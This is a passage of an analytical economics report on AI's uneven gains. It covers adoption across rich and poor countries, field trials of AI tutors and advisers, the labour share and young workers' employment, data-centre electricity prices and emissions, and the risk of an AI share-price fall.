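| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude use per person, world average = 1 | Israel 7 | India 0.27 |
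| World Bank, 2026 | Small formal firms using AI chatbots | About 25 per cent (United States) | About 20 per cent (average of six countries) |

Factors other than income also affect how widely people use AI. The United States gets most of the investment, but Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index ranks it only 24th for use of generative AI, at 28.3 per cent of the population, far behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The countries ahead of it are mainly rich, however, so this example gives the objection only limited support.

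The last row of the table, which looks the most encouraging, comes from a World Bank survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Small firms there were nearly as likely to use chatbots as small American firms. The American sample contained only 392 firms of all sizes, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. However, none of the six countries is low-income, and the survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, whereas more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. The Bank also finds larger gaps for more complex uses of AI, which probably raise productivity most.

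AI has spread to poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did, as the Bank emphasizes. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But about 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries and about 1.4 billion in high-income ones, so if each group produces half the traffic, use per person is still almost five times as high in the high-income countries.

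### Cheaper models and open weights

A $20 monthly AI subscription costs $240 a year, which is about half a per cent of average income in a country where that income is $50,000 and about 5 per cent where it is $5,000. Casual users can avoid this cost by using free versions, but a business that builds AI into its own product has to pay for every use or find a model it can run itself.

*Open-weight* models make the second option possible. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and charge for access. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral publish the weights. A company in Nairobi can download one of these models, train it further on Swahili text and run it on its own or rented computers without paying the developer for each answer.

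Open weights also help people who never download a model. Any cloud company can offer the same model, so competition tends to push the price towards the cost of computing, and developers of closed models have to account for this. A decent free alternative also limits the market power of what Korinek and colleagues call "superstar countries". The World Bank reports that the cost of using advanced models has fallen considerably.

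Adapting a model takes far less money than creating one. SEA-LION, for South-East Asian languages, and Latam-GPT, for Latin America, sometimes outperform the largest global models in local languages. The Bank also promotes what it calls "small AI". This can be a model small enough to work offline on a phone, or a large one on a distant server that people reach by text message or voice call. Nuru, an offline phone app, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers, whom governments employ to advise farmers.

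Poor countries cannot count on these conditions lasting. The share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020, according to the Bank. Developers can keep future models closed, though they cannot take back those that people have already downloaded. Price cuts mostly apply to older models. Serving millions of users also still requires data centres and chips, which a few countries control.

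### Electricity, connectivity, language and skills

For many people, a lack of electricity, internet access or reading skills is now a bigger obstacle than price, and it makes even a free chatbot of little use. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. Some 89 per cent of ten-year-olds in the region could not read and understand a simple text.

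Voice services get around part of this. Many more adults in poor countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone, and a farmer can call an AI adviser without being able to read. But the service has to understand the farmer's language, and most of the text that developers use to train models is in a few languages. For this reason, Lelapa AI, an African company, trained its InkubaLM model directly in five African languages.

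AI that seems excellent in the country that built it can work poorly elsewhere, and language is only one reason. In Nigeria, an AI tool for doctors recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from data on rich countries, where such tests are routine. A British model for assessing patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on Vietnamese data because the patients were so different. An AI system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes rejected more than 20 per cent of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in their clinics.

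A shortage of skilled programmers is a smaller obstacle than a lack of knowledge among the people who would use AI tools. AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. But firms that have not adopted AI mostly blame cost and a lack of information, and governments in poorer countries report that citizens and front-line workers lack the skills to use it. Training can fix this lack of knowledge faster than a country can build a power grid.

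### What field experiments have found

Adoption figures do not measure whether AI helps people. Researchers have tested this in poor countries by giving some people access to an AI tool and comparing them with similar people who did not have it.

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran one such trial in Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary pupils attended after-school sessions where they practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Their English scores ended up 0.23 standard deviations higher than those of pupils who were not offered the sessions, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59 per cent of it. The researchers equate the programme's gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which is impressive but also reflects how little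 pupils there normally learn in a year.

The pupils in the comparison group received no extra lessons, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from extra time with a teacher. Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with better marks gained more than the rest.

In a longer trial in Ghana, pupils used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. According to the World Bank, they learned nearly a full school year's worth of extra mathematics, at a cost of about $5 each. They too had more lesson time than the comparison group, but even half that effect would be very good value.

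The results for business advice are less encouraging. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a random group a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no effect on average revenue and profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, but struggling ones did about 8 per cent worse than they would have with the guide.

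This is the reverse of the American customer-support study, where novices gained most. The work probably explains the difference, since a support agent gets a customer's question and a suggested reply, while a shopkeeper has to decide which problem to ask about and whether the advice makes sense. In Kenya, the struggling owners also asked about harder problems, which no chatbot can easily solve for somebody short of money and customers. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might give better advice, but it would not fix those shortages.

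In health care, a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan facilities found that mothers with access to the PROMPTS chatbot learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. In Bangladesh, AI image analysis let clinics screen nearly 40 per cent more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. These results are useful, but neither measures whether patients became healthier. The Bank finds that only 0.2 per cent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

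Some evidence on financial gains comes from the Indian state of Telangana, where smallholders who received AI weather forecasts changed their plans according to the risk they faced. Some raised their farm spending by as much as a third, while others made net savings of up to $560. Those are large sums for a smallholder, and the forecasts didn't require an AI company in Telangana or farmers to use a chatbot.

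The experiments are good evidence that AI built elsewhere can help people in countries that invest little in it, but much weaker evidence that it raises national income. Better schooling takes many years to affect output, and the only one of these trials that measured business results found no average gain.

### Where the World Bank and the UN disagree

The World Bank organises its case around capabilities, concentration and complements. "Capabilities" refers to AI's ability to do skilled mental work that is scarce in poor countries. Training enough doctors and agronomists takes generations, so a tool that lets a nurse read a scan could be worth more in Malawi than in Germany. The Bank's slogan is that AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, which goes well beyond what the experiments have found.

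The World Bank comes closest to the UN report's position when it discusses concentration. It accepts that a few companies in a few countries control the best models, the chips and the data centres, and that this makes other countries dependent on them. But it also sees an advantage in concentration, because other countries can adapt what these companies build without spending nearly as much. The largest American technology companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

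Complements are the things that make AI useful, such as electricity, internet access, schools, local data and competent institutions. The Bank thinks poor countries might gain less from AI mainly because they lack them. It therefore advises most countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local needs, and to leave frontier models to the few countries that can afford to build them.

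At current rates of adoption and with today's mix of jobs, the Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. About two-thirds of that difference arises because advanced economies use AI much more. Suppose the gains were 2 per cent in advanced economies and 1 per cent in developing ones. If developing countries used AI as widely as advanced ones, their gain would rise to roughly 1.7 per cent, even if every data centre stayed where it is.

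The Bank and the UN's economists largely agree about where things are heading but not about the cause. The Bank's estimate suggests that the share of people and firms using AI is a much better sign of who will gain than the spending shares in the UN report, and Cerutti and colleagues' results point the same way. The UN's mid-year update moved toward this view by noting how quickly some middle-income countries were adopting AI.

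In the most optimistic scenario that the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. More than halfway through the decade, official figures show nothing like this, so the scenario is useful mainly as an illustration. If those rates lasted ten years, developing countries would be about 8 per cent richer than without AI, but their output would rise by only 13 per cent relative to that of advanced economies, rather than the 33 per cent expected without AI. This result could support both the World Bank's description of a historic opportunity and the UN's description of widening disparities.

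## Who could lose inside countries through jobs, wages and electricity bills?

A country can gain from AI overall while many of its people lose. Software may replace workers or weaken their bargaining power, and households may pay more for electricity because data centres use so much of it.

### How AI could lower the labour share

The United Nations warns that AI may reduce labour's share of income and increase the returns to capital. It cites Acemoglu, who expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. He also expects AI to increase inequality among workers less than earlier automation did, because it affects jobs at most levels of pay.

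Suppose a company that processes insurance claims has $100 in sales, of which $60 goes to its workers and $40 to the owners of its capital. AI then takes over a third of the work. That work used to cost $20 in wages and now costs $8 in software, which saves $12.

| | Wages | Capital, software and profit | Total | Labour share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60 | $40 | $100 | 60 |
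| With AI, same price | $40 | $60 | $100 | 40 |
| With AI, price 12 per cent lower | $40 | $48 | $88 | 45 |
| Lower price and 50 per cent more sales | $60 | $72 | $132 | 45 |
| Lower price and new tasks for the displaced workers | $60 | $48 | $108 | 56 |

If the company doesn't change its price, its owners get the $12 and the labour share falls to 40 per cent. If competitors force it to cut its price, customers get the $12, but the labour share still falls, to 45 per cent.

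If the lower price leads customers to buy 50 per cent more, the wage bill returns to $60 and nobody has to lose a job. The labour share stays at 45 per cent, though, because payments to capital grow by the same proportion. A 50 per cent increase is a lot to expect from a 12 per cent price cut. It might happen with legal advice, which many people go without because it is expensive. It won't happen with insurance claims, because cheaper processing doesn't increase the number of car accidents.

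New tasks do more for the labour share. Suppose AI creates work that needs little capital, such as handling appeals against automated decisions, and the displaced workers earn the same $20 doing it. Wages are then $60 out of $108, or 56 per cent. Nobody knows whether AI will create enough such work, or whether the displaced workers will be able to do it.

Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If national income rises by 10 per cent while the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, workers' total income rises by 4.5 per cent. Inequality usually still increases, because a minority of people own most of the capital.

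### Firms that adopted AI early

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured these opposing effects at American firms between 2010 and 2023. They searched CVs for employees who had built AI systems, worked out what each system did, and matched those functions to the tasks in each occupation. Once a firm had AI for a task, its job advertisements mentioned the related skills less often.

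Firms that adopt AI may have been growing quickly anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues instead used differences in where firms had traditionally recruited. If a bank had always hired from a university that later began to produce many AI specialists, it could adopt AI more cheaply than a rival that hired elsewhere, for reasons that had little to do with how well either bank was doing.

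The effect on jobs depended on how much of an occupation's work AI could do. A customer-service chatbot affects most of an agent's work, whereas software that files expense reports frees an employee to do other things. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A similar increase in the concentration of exposure in a few tasks raised that share by about 7.5 per cent.

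After both effects, highly exposed and well-paid occupations shrank by about 3.1 per cent relative to the least exposed ones at the same firm. But firms that used AI grew faster and employed more people in those occupations, which slightly more than offset the loss. Some people lost ground even though AI could not do any of their work. Food preparation workers, for example, fell behind because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

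The UN report cites this study as evidence that growth at AI-using firms offsets the losses. The evidence is good for the AI of the 2010s, but the UN's economists don't mention that the data largely exclude generative AI. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, but the balance between them could change. A language model can do part of almost every task in many office jobs, which makes it more like the chatbot than the expense software.

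Business surveys cited by the United Nations suggest that generative AI has replaced people mainly in customer support and administrative processing. Firms had often outsourced this work already, so some of the lost jobs were probably abroad and would not appear in American employment figures. The UN's economists also cite a World Economic Forum projection that by 2030 employment of bank tellers, data entry clerks and administrative assistants could fall by about 20 per cent, while some specialist data jobs double.

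### What happened to young workers

The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses anonymous monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for firms that were clients throughout January 2021 to July 2025. It divides occupations into five groups using exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu and Arnon also used to forecast productivity.

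The UN report cites a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent. A footnote in the report gives the number of workers covered as 25 million, but that is roughly how many people the payroll company ADP handles wages for. The study's sample had between 3.5 and 5 million workers in any month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. It is still far larger than that of the Current Population Survey, the main American household survey on employment, which reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages.

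Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the fall happened only because the firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs had a bad few years. They compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, and employment in the most exposed jobs still fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The losses were in occupations where people mainly used the AI model Claude to do the work for them, while employment of young people grew in those where people mainly used it to help with their own work. Salaries hardly changed.

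One possible explanation is that AI has learned what textbooks teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but not what people pick up on the job. Experience seems to protect workers less in occupations with few graduates, where the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers as old as 40. This may matter more for inequality than the troubles of young programmers, who tend to have better alternatives.

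The UN's figure is out of date. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and improves the matching of job titles to exposure ratings.

| Employment in the ADP sample, November 2022 to June 2026 | Change, per cent |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6 |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4 |
| Workers aged 35–40 | +11 |
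| Workers aged 22–25 | about −2 |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | about −11 |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10 |

The headline result of the revision is that employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. The gap overstates lost opportunities if some young people chose a different occupation. A graduate who trains as a nurse instead of becoming a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the gap counts the same person twice.

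The table also contains the best evidence against fears of mass unemployment, which is that employment in the most exposed occupations has grown, though more slowly than average. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

### Was it AI or interest rates?

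The most detailed objection comes from *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026). Both economists work at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but their argument deserves attention because it uses job advertisements, which the payroll study did not cover.

They first note that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and that almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer-service workers had already happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this early fall, firms would have had to redesign their work around an unreliable chatbot within about six months. OpenAI released the version for large companies only in August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10 per cent of large American businesses even planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

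Job advertisements fell even earlier. Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million of them and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. About 38 per cent of workers in these occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2 per cent of those in the least exposed occupations. The two economists consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

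They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to target young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, everyone gets a year older and no 22-year-olds are left. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter without any dismissals, while the next group up stays the same size because the 25-year-olds who turn 26 replace those who age out of it.

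In their reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly accept the point about timing. Once they compare workers within the same firm, the fall becomes noticeable only in 2024, and they attribute at least some of the earlier decline to other causes. (The starting date is easy to get wrong. Stanford HAI describes the fall of nearly 20 per cent in employment of young software developers as a fall since 2024, whereas the original study measures it from a peak in late 2022.)

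Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't accept that interest rates explain the rest. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite research that found people in easily automated jobs suffer more when rates rise. Brynjolfsson's team used data from the same research and found that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Both findings can be true, because the jobs that older machines could easily automate are often not the ones that language models can do. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI.

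The interest-rate explanation has since weakened, because the gap continued to widen until June 2026, long after rates had peaked. The hiring-freeze example still shows how a modest fall in hiring can produce a large fall in young people's employment. But it applies whatever caused firms to stop hiring, so it doesn't rule out AI.

Advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel up to August 2025, which is harder to reconcile with the AI explanation. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen more. However, advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, and their connection with employment has been weak in recent years.

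Brynjolfsson and colleagues give other reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. ADP's clients in the sample are mostly larger firms, and exposed occupations are overrepresented among their staff.

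AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations since 2024, but the 19 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of its effect.

### Other evidence from 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates. They chose June to August 2026 because graduates' unemployment peaks in summer and AI had by then become common at work. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

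They then added people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. This raised the graduates' rate by almost two percentage points, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

These results conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, so doesn't raise the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu also used the Current Population Survey, which includes few recent graduates in any one month and could miss a small effect. But it would have shown the catastrophe for graduates that several business leaders had predicted for that summer.

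In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that workers highly exposed to AI have become less likely to find or switch jobs since language models arrived, and that the decline has been larger than for other workers. Highly exposed workers have also changed what they do within their jobs more often. This fits the idea that people with jobs adapt to AI while those without them find it harder to get hired.

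In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had no effect on workers' earnings or hours. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that early-career employment fell there too, but that the Danish researchers could rule out AI as the cause. The Danish study dates from 2025, though, and the American gap has widened since. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is premature to conclude that AI has harmed particular groups.

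Employers expect more change than has happened so far. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, one-third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, while almost half expected little or no change. Cuts were most likely in customer service, supply chains and software engineering. These expectations are a weak basis for a forecast, because managers have often been wrong about what a new technology would let them do.

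In October 2026, UN DESA named women, young people, older people, people with disabilities, migrants, Indigenous Peoples and low-income communities as especially vulnerable to AI and other economic changes, according to Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026). Together these groups make up most of humanity, but the employment studies support a much narrower claim about young people in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American women are more exposed to AI than men on average, but exposure alone doesn't mean they will lose work.

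### Bias in hiring

AI can also affect who gets the jobs that remain. The United Nations reports that 90 per cent of the heads of human resources at Fortune 500 companies say they use AI tools in hiring, and that language models can favour some social groups over others. This bias may come from a model's training data or from the way its developers adjusted its behaviour.

The UN's economists don't estimate how many people this affects, and "using AI tools" could mean anything from scheduling interviews to rejecting applicants. Human recruiters are biased too, so AI makes hiring less fair only if it is worse than they are or if its errors are harder for applicants to avoid. The second possibility is a real concern because someone rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but if many employers use the same model, its flaws may count against that person at all of them.

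### How data centres raise other people's bills

In a separate box on data centres' electricity use, the UN report cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast that they will consume close to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. That is more than double their current consumption, according to Macao News. Other forecasts differ widely.

Data centres should account for only about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, but their concentration is a problem. About 85 per cent of their current electricity use is in the United States, Europe and China, mostly in a few regions.

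Data centres can affect other customers through the wholesale market, where suppliers buy power from generators. In many such markets, the operator calls on the cheapest power stations first, and the most expensive one it needs sets the price for everyone. Suppose a region uses 100 megawatt-hours in an hour and the last power station it needs charges $40 for each. A new data centre uses another 10, and the operator has to turn to an old gas plant that charges $60. The other customers now pay

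100 × ($60 − $40) = $2,000

more for that hour, although they use no more electricity than before. The money goes to the owners of the power stations. High prices should eventually encourage companies to build new ones, but permits, construction and grid connections take years.

The United Nations reports that wholesale electricity prices in parts of the United States with many data centres were up to 257 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2020. This is the extreme case, and it is measured from a year when the pandemic had reduced demand. Household bills rise by much less than wholesale prices. If wholesale power makes up 40 per cent of a bill, a 20 per cent rise in its price raises the bill by 8 per cent.

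Data centres also need new power lines and substations. Regulators usually spread the cost over all customers, even when data centres are the main reason for the work, because a stronger grid benefits everyone. As a result, a pensioner can end up helping to pay for a connection that Amazon or Google needed. But where the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by paying part of the fixed costs.

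### Dublin and Virginia

Data centres use about 80 per cent of Dublin's electricity, according to the United Nations. Two suppliers, Energia and Bord Gáis Energy, raised their prices by more than 10 per cent in October 2025, citing the cost of investing in the grid. The UN's economists don't separate the investment that data centres required from what the Irish grid needed anyway, so it's unclear how much data centres contributed to the increases.

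The United Nations also writes that the State of Virginia plans to raise base electricity rates by 15 per cent in 2026 and 2027 to pay for a larger grid. The plan came from Dominion Energy, a private utility, and needed the state regulator's approval. In the same passage, the United Nations says that Virginia has nearly a third of the world's data centres. That can't be right by number, because it would mean more than 3,000 sites, over half of the American total in Stanford HAI's count.

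In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved smaller rate increases than Dominion had requested. It also created a separate class, starting in 2027, for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. These customers must pay for at least 85 per cent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60 per cent of the generating capacity, even if they use less.

This protects households if Dominion builds power lines for a data centre that never opens or uses less electricity than its owner predicted, but it doesn't protect them from higher wholesale prices. In the example above, the other customers would still pay $2,000 more for their power even if the data centre paid for every cable it needs.

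### How large the increases could be

The UN's figures for whole countries come from *Power Hungry*, an IMF working paper by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025). *Power Hungry* uses forecasts of data-centre demand in a model of the world economy that covers many countries and industries. As the UN report presents the results, AI alone could make American electricity 8.6 per cent dearer between 2025 and 2030. The increase would be smaller in China, at 5.6 per cent, and smaller still in Europe, at 3.6 per cent. These increases average about 1.7, 1.1 and 0.7 per cent a year.

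The American figure of 8.6 per cent describes an unfavourable case, in which renewable energy grows slowly and companies build few new power lines. The UN's economists say that prices will depend on how fast supply and the grid expand, but they don't explain that the figure already assumes problems with both. Elsewhere in the chapter, they write that AI will push prices up "sharply". Bogmans and colleagues call the increases "manageable", which seems a better word for 1.7 per cent a year, at least as a national average.

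Nobody knows how much electricity AI will need, partly because models keep getting more efficient, so power companies may hesitate to build for demand that might never come. Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *AI Needs More Abundant Power Supplies to Keep Driving Economic Growth*, warn that this uncertainty could delay investment and raise electricity prices.

Electricity prices in 2026 are a poor test of the forecast. The war in the Middle East interrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas, which many countries in Europe and Asia burn to make electricity, so higher bills there may have little to do with AI.

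Even a manageable increase is harder on poorer households, because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity and can't easily use less. Suppose one household earns $25,000 a year and spends $1,500 on electricity, while another earns $200,000 and spends $3,000. An increase of 8.6 per cent costs the first household $129, or 0.5 per cent of its income, and the second $258, or 0.13 per cent. The richer household is also more likely to own shares in the companies that build the data centres.

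A data centre employs few people once construction ends, so local jobs do little to offset higher electricity bills. High electricity prices could even lead to job losses if factories that use a lot of power move away, as some energy-intensive industries have done.

Poor countries mostly escape this problem because AI investment is concentrated elsewhere and they have few data centres. The cost falls on people who live near those who benefit from the investment.

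### What 1.7 gigatons means

The cost that does cross borders is climate change. The United Nations writes that electricity for data centres will add about 1.7 gigatons of greenhouse gases between 2025 and 2030, "equivalent to about 4.5 per cent of global emissions in 2025". A hasty reader could conclude that AI will raise the world's emissions by 4.5 per cent. But the 1.7 gigatons build up over the whole period, and the UN's economists compare them with a single year, when the world emits roughly 37.8 gigatons of carbon dioxide from energy:

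1.7 ÷ 37.8 = 4.5 per cent

An addition of 1.7 gigatons over six years would average 0.28 gigatons a year, or about 0.75 per cent of annual emissions. The yearly amount would grow towards 2030 as data centres multiply. Bogmans and colleagues also estimate that global emissions would rise by 1.2 per cent. Modern Power Systems' *AI's economic gains outweigh carbon cost, says the IMF* describes this as a cumulative increase, but a total of 1.7 gigatons would be only about 0.75 per cent of emissions over the six years. The 1.2 per cent is more likely to be the increase in 2030 alone.

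Greener energy policies could limit the added emissions to 1.3 gigatons, according to Modern Power Systems. The IMF values the damage from each ton at $39, for a total of $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion, and concludes that the economic gains from AI would be larger. That comparison doesn't account for how the gains and damage are distributed. Most of the gains would go to people who use AI or own shares in it, while a farmer in a drought-prone country with no data centres would bear some of the damage.

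## Could a fall in AI share prices hurt poorer countries?

A crash in AI shares could cost people money even in countries like Angola and Laos, where few own shares in Nvidia. Some of the funds that hold AI shares also lend to governments in Africa and Asia, and American companies and households buy much of what other countries sell. The UN warns in its report that a sharp fall in technology shares could tighten credit across borders, but it doesn't say how likely this is. The ways a crash would spread are well understood, but its size and how much of it would reach the poorest countries are much less certain.

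### How expensive the shares are

The simplest way to judge a share price is to divide it by the company's earnings per share over the past year. A single year's earnings can mislead, though, because profits fall sharply in recessions and rise sharply in booms. The CAPE ratio, which the economist Robert Shiller popularised, therefore divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings per share over the past ten years.

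Suppose a company earned $2 a share in each of five years and $4 in each of the next five, after inflation. Its average is $3, so if a share costs $120, the CAPE ratio is

120 ÷ 3 = 40

The ratio for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, averaged 27.7 between 2000 and 2025, according to the United Nations. By late 2025 it was close to 40, a level it had previously reached only around the peak of the dot-com boom. The share price in the example would have to fall by 31 per cent, to $83, to bring the ratio back to 27.7.

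But the ratio can fall without a crash. If the company keeps earning $4 a share, its ten-year average will reach $4 after five more years, and its CAPE ratio will be 30 if the price is still $120. The ratio makes fast-growing companies look more expensive than they are, and these companies now make up a large part of the index.

The CAPE ratio is also a poor guide to when shares will fall. It was about 28 in December 1996, when Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, raised concerns about "irrational exuberance". The S&P 500 then doubled before peaking in March 2000, and even at its low in October 2002 it was slightly higher than on the day Greenspan spoke. A high ratio has been better at predicting weak returns over the following decade than a crash in the following year. Whether the ratio looks high also depends on the average used for comparison. Measured against the average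 since 1881, which is about 17, American shares have looked expensive for most of the past thirty years.

The UN's economists have stronger evidence for their warning that the gains are concentrated in a few sectors. A handful of technology firms made up 33 per cent of the S&P 500 in October 2025, according to Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt*. If their shares lost half their value and all others stayed the same, the index would fall by about 16 per cent. Pension funds that track the index would take that loss even if they had never chosen to invest in AI.

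Technology shares have also boomed in developing economies. An MSCI index of their technology companies rose by more than 50 per cent in the first ten months of 2025, according to the United Nations, while the S&P 500 rose by about 15 per cent. MSCI counts Taiwan and South Korea as emerging markets, so the index largely reflects the chipmakers that supply the AI boom. A fall would do little direct harm to investors in the poorest countries, who had little to gain from the rise.

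### Earnings, and the dot-com comparison

In October 2025 the IMF saw "some parallels" between the AI boom and the late 1990s, when optimism about the internet pushed up share prices. When that earlier boom ended, the Nasdaq, an index of mainly technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value in two and a half years. Many of the companies had never made a profit.

The best argument that AI is different is that its largest companies make a lot of money. The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* reports that the IMF considers shares less overvalued than before the dot-com crash because earnings are stronger. According to 后 (2026), *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, the IMF still found the core AI companies profitable in its October 2026 stability report, which has eased pressure on their valuations.

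Technology shares have also risen less than one might expect since the UN's economists finished their report. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, stood at 26,517 on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise*. That is slightly above its peak of about 26,000 in October 2025. Because the companies leading the boom have reported exceptional earnings growth since then, their shares are probably cheaper relative to profits than when the UN's economists called them stretched.

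The UN's economists also worried that American firms had bought AI equipment early to avoid tariffs and might cut back in 2026. The firms did not cut back, and the largest technology companies have greatly increased their spending.

High profits today do not prove that AI shares are reasonably priced, because some of those profits depend on the boom itself. Nvidia earns money when other companies build data centres, so its profits would fall just when investors lost faith in AI. A share that looks reasonably priced at 30 times earnings can turn out to be very expensive, at 60 times earnings, if earnings halve.

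Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and has no long record of earnings for investors to judge it by. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December, Fortune reported. The business cannot have changed enough in two weeks to explain these swings.

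Anthropic's securities filing, as Fortune described it in November, contains evidence for optimists and pessimists alike. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, however, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, that is about thirteen years of revenue:

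895 ÷ (4 × 17) = 13.2

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year, and the commitments would soon look manageable. If growth stopped, Anthropic could not meet them from sales, and the companies that had built data centres for it would have to find other customers. The price therefore depends on several more years of rapid growth, which is possible but not safe to assume.

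On the day the shares began trading, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called enthusiasm for AI "way too high". EconoTimes reports that she saw no major correction at that point but expected "perhaps a little bit more" of a correction.

### Borrowing to build data centres

A fall in share prices does more damage when people have borrowed against the assets behind the shares. Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data centre with $300 million of its own money and $700 million in loans. If the building and its chips lose 20 per cent of their value, the company's stake falls from $300 million to $100 million. If they lose 40 per cent, the company's stake is worth nothing and the lenders are owed $100 million more than the assets are worth.

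The large technology companies paid for most of their early AI spending with their own cash, which limited this risk. According to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (April 2026), they have increasingly borrowed from public bond markets and private lenders, and some projections put total investment above $3.4 trillion by 2030.

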